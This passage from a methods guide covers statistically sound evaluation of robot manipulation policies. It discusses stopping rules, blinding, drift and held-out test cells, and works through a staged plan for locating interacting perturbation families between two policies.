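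AnyRank can also use a guess, for example from a world model, about which comparisons will be easy. The guess affects only efficiency, provided the evaluator fixes the rule for sharing the allowance before the first trial. The limit on false rankings held even when the world model's scores had almost no correlation with real performance (0.05). Good guesses saved surprisingly few trials. With a correlation of 0.89, ranking the policies took 195 instead of 204.

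Whether a correction is necessary depends on the claim. Snyder and colleagues wanted to show that one policy was better than another on all three simulated tasks in a set. They tested each task at the 1% level and, using Bonferroni, reported a combined error rate of 3%. But their claim requires all three tests to succeed. If the policy is no better on even one task, they can wrongly claim that it is better on all three only if that task's test gives a false positive, so the error rate is at most 1%. An evaluator who wants to show that ρ exceeds 0.75 for every pair can likewise test each pair at the full 5%, but one who claims that ρ is below 1 for at least one pair has to correct for the number of pairs tested.

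### When a Bayesian stopping rule is enough

A team choosing which of its own policies to develop further may not need a guaranteed false-alarm rate. It can update the odds between the robust and interpolating hypotheses after every trial and stop when they reach, say, 20 to 1. If both hypotheses make exact predictions and start with even odds, this rule also guarantees a false-alarm rate. When the robust hypothesis is true, the chance that the odds ever reach 20 to 1 against it is at most one in 20, for the same reason as in N-SCORE.

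The guarantee weakens if the starting odds are uneven. If the team starts at 4 to 1 in favour of interpolation, the evidence only has to multiply the odds by 5, and the chance of a false alarm can be as high as one in five. The guarantee disappears if neither prediction is right, as in the earlier example where a robust policy under unexpectedly harsh perturbations looked like an interpolating one.

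A common rule is to start with a vague prior that favors neither policy and stop when the probability that one is better exceeds 95%. This is nearly the same as repeating an ordinary one-sided test after every trial. Even when the policies are equally good, the rule will eventually declare a winner if the evaluator keeps running trials.

A sceptical reader of a published result can reasonably ask for the priors the evaluator recorded before testing, and for the conclusion under priors that favour it less. It is most useful to ask for a simulation of the whole procedure, including the choice of cells, on an imaginary policy with no interactions. A thousand simulated tests would measure a 5% false-alarm rate to within about 0.7 points (one standard error) and require only computing time. If the procedure gives too many false alarms, the evaluator can raise the required odds before using the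 robot.

### Drift during an adaptive run

All these guarantees assume that the robot stays the same throughout the test. Adaptive selection makes drift more harmful because the mix of cells changes during the session. Suppose the evaluator runs the nominal and single-family trials in the morning and the crossed trials in the afternoon, when worn gripper pads have reduced the policy's successes by 15%. A policy with a ρ of 1 would then appear to have a ρ of 0.85, the same as OpenVLA-OFT's average in LIBERO-Plus.

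Interleaving prevents this. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), a comparison of robot policies on two-armed tasks, runs every policy from one starting arrangement, in random order, before moving to the next arrangement. Changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention then affect all the policies about equally. The same protection applies to the sequential test for ρ if the evaluator runs the four cells in each group close together and in random order. If drift multiplies all four success rates by the same factor, it cannot change which of the two products is larger, so the limit on false alarms still holds. For a perturbation family that is slow to change, such as camera position, interleaving means moving the equipment within every group, which may be the slowest part of the test.

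In some tests, trials depend on each other by design. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of industrial tasks, doesn't reset the scene between jobs, so a part dropped in one job can spoil the next. The paper recommends treating a whole run as one observation, or modelling the dependence between jobs. Under the first option, ten runs of 20 jobs count as ten observations, and a sequential test that counted them as 200 could stop far too soon.

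### Evaluators who know which policy is running

An operator who hopes the new policy will win may place a cup slightly closer to where that policy grasps well, or count a borderline trial as a success. A computer can choose the policy for each trial and show the operator only how to set up the scene. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend that the people who recorded the demonstrations should not run the evaluation, because they know which arrangements help the robot most.

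Blinding is less complete in a perturbation test because an operator who moves a camera knows it has moved. The evaluator can still hide the policy's identity, the running totals and the current odds from the operator. Adaptive selection makes the totals easier to guess, since an operator who keeps returning to the same cell will suspect that its results are notable. The random trials make that pattern less obvious. For borderline outcomes, a second person can score the recordings without knowing the policy or the earlier results.

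### Developers who train on the published cells

Once an evaluator publishes the cells, developers can collect demonstrations in exactly those combinations. A policy that interpolates between them will then pass a test meant to detect interpolation. Choosing the best of many training runs by their scores on the published cells has a similar effect, even without cheating.

The evaluator can publish the families, the severity ranges and a sample of cells for development, and hold back the other cells. The seven-family grid described at the start has 189 cells with exactly two families perturbed, so an evaluator could publish 60 and draw from the remaining 129. If a policy does much better on the published cells than on randomly chosen held-back ones, its developers have probably tuned it to the test. A held-back cell can't be reused for this comparison once its results are public, so each round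 needs new ones.

*Mulligan* applies the same principle to starting states. It improves policies over several rounds of data collection, and each round's evaluation trials influence what the next round collects. For one cable-routing task, it therefore scored all 15 policies together at the end, on a block of starting states that no policy had met in collection or earlier evaluation. In simulation, it also fixed in advance which training checkpoint to score, which guards against testing several and reporting the best. An evaluator who accepts policies from outside developers can likewise ask for one checkpoint, submitted before the held-back cells are drawn.

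## A worked test plan for two policies and six families

Suppose an evaluator has to choose between two policies, A and B, for an arm that puts parts into trays. The policies, success rates and budgets here are invented. The six perturbation families are camera position, lighting, the arm's starting position, background, image noise and object layout. Both policies succeed in 95% of nominal trials and in 88% of trials with any one family perturbed, the setting recommended earlier for crossing six families.

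Each perturbation family multiplies policy A's success rate by 0.88/0.95 = 0.926, so with k families applied, the rate is 0.95 × 0.926^k. Policy B has the same success rate, except that it is halved when the camera and the arm's starting position are both perturbed. ρ is therefore 1 for every pair of families under both policies, except for camera and arm position under B, where it is 0.5.

| Families on | Policy A | Policy B, camera and arm position not both on | Policy B, both on |
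|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 88% | – |
| 2 | 82% | 82% | 41% |
| 3 | 76% | 76% | 38% |
| 4 | 70% | 70% | 35% |
| 5 | 65% | 65% | 32% |
| 6 | 60% | – | 30% |

No number of nominal and single-family trials can distinguish these policies, because any set of results in those seven cells is equally likely under A and B.

Testing all 15 pairs would work, but with 40 trials per policy on each pair, it would take 15 × 40 × 2 = 1,200 trials, or 20 hours at a minute each. With the camera and arm position perturbed, A would succeed in about 33 of 40 trials and B in about 16. The remaining 1,120 trials would show only that the two policies do equally well on the other 14 pairs.

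### Stage one: all six families on

A cell with all six families turned on includes every pair, so the evaluator can detect a damaging interaction before knowing which pair causes it. In this cell, policy A succeeds in 60% of trials and policy B in 30%.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calculates that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 trials per policy, for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level. For 60% and 30%, the same formula gives

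n = [1.96√(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84√(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² / 0.3² = 42.

With 40 trials per policy, the chance of detecting the difference between A and B is about 78%, compared with only about a quarter with ten trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark that runs ten trials per task, reports that a single task's success rate has a 95% interval of about ±30 points when the rate is near 50%.

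The evaluator can improve the chance of detecting a problem by accepting more false alarms at this stage. Woods and Lewis (2015), in *Design of Experiments for Screening*, note that experimenters commonly do this in two-stage tests, because a factor wrongly dropped in the first stage is not tested again. Testing at the 20% significance level raises the chance of detecting B's problem from 78% to 93%. One in five comparisons between equally good policies would then advance to stage two unnecessarily, but the final claim rests on new trials in stage three.

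The evaluator should also compare B's measured success with its own predicted success, since B might do worse than A simply because each family harms it more. If B succeeded in 78% of trials under each family alone, it would reach 30% with all six on without any interaction. The single-family trials are needed to check for this, even though they can't distinguish A from B. With 40 trials in each of the six cells, the average single-family rate has a standard error of about 2 points, which is enough to rule out 78%. With 100 nominal trials as well, the prediction for B is 60% with a standard error of 11 points, and the measured 30% is about 2.3 standard errors below it.

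### Stage two: finding the pair

The simplest way to find the pair is to switch off one family at a time and leave the other five on. This takes 6 × 40 = 240 trials on policy B.

| Family switched off | Policy B's success |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Camera | 65% |
| Arm position | 65% |
| Any of the other four | 32% |

Switching off either perturbation in the damaging pair restores B's success to A's level. Camera and arm position would have the two highest rates about 99% of the time with 40 trials per cell, and about 86% of the time with 20.

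Together with the nominal, single-family and all-on cells, these six make a 14-cell plan that Woods and Lewis call a systematic fractional replicate design. Researchers have often used it to find the influential inputs of medical and biological simulations. For each family, it compares the effect of switching that family on when the others are on with its effect when they are off. On the multiplicative scale, the comparison for the camera is

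(0.300/0.648)/(0.88/0.95) = 0.50.

The result is also 0.50 for arm position and 1 for each of the other four families. The ratio combines all the interactions that involve a family, so it shows which families are responsible but not always which of them interact with each other.

Halving the list, a common way to find one faulty part, often fails when the fault appears only when two families are combined. Woods and Lewis describe a version called sequential bifurcation, which repeatedly splits a group of factors in two and keeps any half that has an effect. If the evaluator splits the six families into two groups of three, nine of the 15 possible pairs have one family in each group. If the faulty pair is one of those nine, B would succeed in 76% of trials with either group on, just as A does, and the problem would seem to have disappeared.

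### Choosing the groups adaptively

The evaluator could instead choose each group of families based on the results so far. This resembles group testing, in which a laboratory pools blood samples to find a few infected people with fewer tests. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing using Bayesian Sequential Experimental Design* (2020) scores groups by the expected information gain described earlier, and chooses those whose results should reveal most about which members are positive. That score still applies here, but the best group size is different, because one infected person can make a pooled sample positive, whereas B's success rate halves only if both families are on.

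If each of the 15 pairs is equally likely to be the damaging one, identifying it requires log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits of information. The table gives the expected information from the first trial.

| Families on | Chance that the damaging pair is among them | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 0.036 bits |
| 3 | 20% | 0.071 bits |
| 4 | 40% | 0.087 bits |
| 5 | 67% | 0.069 bits |
| 6 | 100% | 0 bits |

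Groups of four are best. Such a group includes the pair with probability 0.4. The success rate is 70% without the pair and 35% with it, so the average rate is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.56. The entropy of a trial at that rate is 0.990 bits. It would be 0.903 bits if the evaluator knew the pair, so a trial provides 0.087 bits of information about which pair it is. If every trial provided that much, finding the pair would take at least 45 trials.

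The evaluator will probably need more than the minimum of 45 trials, because the 70% and 35% are themselves estimates and the evaluator will want strong evidence for one pair. Some later trials can be more informative, providing about 0.13 bits each when only two pairs are still plausible and just one of them is on. Doubling the minimum to 90 trials seems a reasonable allowance, but simulating the search beforehand would give a better figure.

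The evaluator can choose the groups in batches to limit equipment changes. Scarlett (2018), in *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing*, proves that methods that choose groups in only two or three rounds can come close to the theoretical minimum number of tests. The results are strongest when tests have little noise. Robot trials are very noisy, so the results only suggest that three batches of 30 trials might be enough here.

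### Stage three: confirming the pair with new trials

Stage three tests the pair chosen in the search on new trials, because the results used to choose it can't also confirm it. Policy B runs once from each of 40 new starting states in each of four cells (nominal, camera alone, arm position alone, and both). Policy A runs once from each of the same states with both families on, to check whether the combination is simply harder for any policy. That makes 160 trials on B and 40 on A.

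If the trials are independent, the evaluator would have about a 91% chance of showing that B's ρ is below 1 at the 5% level. An estimate of exactly 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0.33 to 0.76. The whole interval is clearly below 1, but its upper end is just above 0.75, the limit set earlier for an interpolating policy. To show that ρ is below 0.75, the evaluator would need to run more trials.

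### The total budget

Before stage one, the evaluator has to find the severity at which each family, applied alone, leaves a success rate of about 88%. The budget allows 40 trials per family for this, 20 on each policy. If the test covers many tasks, calibrating on all of them would take too many trials. Xiao and colleagues grouped their tasks by difficulty and calibrated on the tasks whose success rates were closest to their group's median.

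| Step | Staged plan | Every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrating severities | 240 | 240 |
| New nominal trials (100 per policy) | 200 | 200 |
| New single-family trials (40 per family and policy) | 480 | 480 |
| Looking for an interaction | 80 | 1,200 |
| Finding the pair by switching off one family at a time | 240 | 0 |
| Confirming the pair | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,440 | 2,320 |

The staged plan takes 24 hours at one minute per trial, compared with almost 39 hours for testing every pair. The search takes 73% fewer trials (320 instead of 1,200), but the whole test takes only 38% fewer because both plans use 920 trials for calibration and measuring separate effects. Choosing groups adaptively, with an allowance of 90 trials, would reduce the staged total to 1,290. If stage one finds no problem, the test ends after 1,000 trials.

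The staged plan has about an 84% chance of detecting, locating and confirming B's weakness, given the lenient threshold in stage one. The plan that tests every pair has about a 90% chance. This larger plan also works better if the policy's weakness isn't a single damaging pair.

### Four ways the plan can fail

The example suits the staged plan because policy B has one strong interaction and no other weakness. The table shows what the evaluator would see for policy B and four other policies.

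| Policy's weakness | All six on | One family switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Policy B: one strong pair | 30% | 65% without camera or arm position, 32% without any other |
| Every pair interacts slightly | 30% | 41% whichever family is off |
| Two interactions that cancel | 60% | 75% without camera or arm position, 56% without lighting or noise, 65% without either of the others |
| Policy B under harsher severities | 3% | 10% without camera or arm position, 5% without any other |
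| One family harmful by itself | 30% | 65% without that family, 32% without any other |

If every pair interacts weakly, with a ρ of 0.955, the 15 values multiply to one half, and stage one looks the same as for B. In stage two, though, all six rates are about 41%, and any differences between them are due to chance. An adaptive search that assumes a single damaging pair would still eventually pick one, but stage three would probably fail to confirm it, since detecting a ρ of 0.955 for one pair takes about 9,000 trials.

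The evaluator should switch to the 32-cell half fraction and estimate the average interaction instead of looking for one pair. Running 20 trials in each cell and adding the earlier nominal and single-family results would measure an average loss of 4.5% per pair with a standard error of about 1.6 points.

This may be the most realistic of the four cases, since the losses Fei and colleagues measured were spread over all 15 pairs. If every pair here had their average ratio of 0.85, and groups of three or more had no additional effect, a predicted 60% with all six families on would fall to about 5%. Interactions are probably weaker at the milder severities used here.

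Interactions can cancel each other out. Suppose camera and arm position have a ρ of 0.87, while lighting and noise have a ρ of 1.15. The product is about 1, so the policy succeeds in 60% of trials with all six perturbation families on, and the evaluator stops after stage one.

At these severities, one helpful interaction can't hide a strong harmful one. The predicted success for a pair is 82%, and success can't exceed 100%, so its ρ can be at most 1.23. Hiding an interaction as strong as B's would take at least four helpful pairs.

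Opposite changes can also cancel within a single cell, as in LIBERO-CTRL. In Sawada and Kasahara's tests at the middle severity, the share of configurations that the policy SmolVLA passed with all six families on was 5.5 percentage points higher than the share it passed under every family separately, although a rerun did not confirm a difference. For nearly all policies and severities, the rates of emergent failures and compensated successes hardly changed when Sawada and Kasahara counted only starting states from which the policy also succeeded without perturbations. An evaluator can check for opposite changes by comparing single-family and all-on trials that begin from the same starting states.

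An evaluator who suspects cancellation should replace stage one with the half fraction or a test of every pair. Either option takes many trials when the interactions are moderate. Showing that A does better than this policy with camera and arm position both perturbed (82% against 71%) would take about 250 trials per policy for that pair of perturbations alone.

Some severities are too harsh to combine. If each family alone leaves 60% success instead of 88%, A succeeds in 6% of trials with all six applied together, and B in 3%. In 40 trials each, A would succeed about twice and B about once, and detecting the difference would take about 750 trials per policy. This problem can arise in real tests. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, 2024) reports that single perturbations lowered the success of five policies by 30% to 50%, and that several together lowered it by more than 75%.

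The evaluator should make the severities milder and repeat stage one. If the site's conditions fix the severities, testing pairs of perturbations is better. With both the camera and arm position perturbed, policy A would succeed in 38% of trials and policy B in 19%, and telling them apart would take about 90 trials per policy.

A policy can also score low with all six families on because one family is harmful by itself. Suppose a policy succeeds in only 44% of trials with the lighting perturbed and in 88% under each other family, and the families don't interact. With all six on, it succeeds in 30% of trials, the same as B. An evaluator who compares it only with A will look for an interacting pair that doesn't exist. The policy's single-family results predict 30%, so its ρ is about 1 and no crossed test is needed to explain the low score. The evaluator should measure how success falls as the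 lighting changes, then repeat the all-on test with lighting at a milder setting.

A family can also be harmless by itself but interact with several others. If the camera had a ρ of 0.87 with each of the other five families, success would rise to 65% with the camera left out, but only to 37% with any one of the others left out. Success is still 88% with the camera alone, so the next step should be to test the five pairs that include it.

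### What to report

Readers can't judge a success rate without knowing how many trials it comes from and what counted as success. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found that only 70 of 113 papers gave the number of trials behind a reported rate. Of the 98 papers that stated a success criterion, no two used the same one.

Policies with similar success rates can also fail in different ways. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies that successfully put an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 trials. When the first policy failed, it usually didn't grasp the bar or dropped it early. The second picked up the bar every time, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. In the example, knowing whether B reaches to one side of the part or never finds it would help an engineer decide what to fix.

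A report on a test like this one should include:

- the success criterion, written before testing, and the number of successes and trials in every cell
- the physical setting of each perturbation, how it varied between trials, and how the evaluator chose it
- which pairs of families the training data combined, covered only separately, or may have covered, and how the starting states relate to those in training
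- the predicted success for each crossed cell, the scale used for the prediction, and ρ with an interval
- the rules for choosing cells and for stopping, every pair examined, and which trials served only to confirm the result
- the dates, operators and order of the trials, who scored them, and whether that person knew which policy was running
- any dependence between trials, such as a shared set-up, and how the analysis allowed for it; *HolidayFactory 1.0* cautions that the usual correction for grouped trials can be unreliable when there are few groups
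- the common ways each policy failed, by cell
- the smallest interaction the test was likely to detect, and any patterns it could have missed
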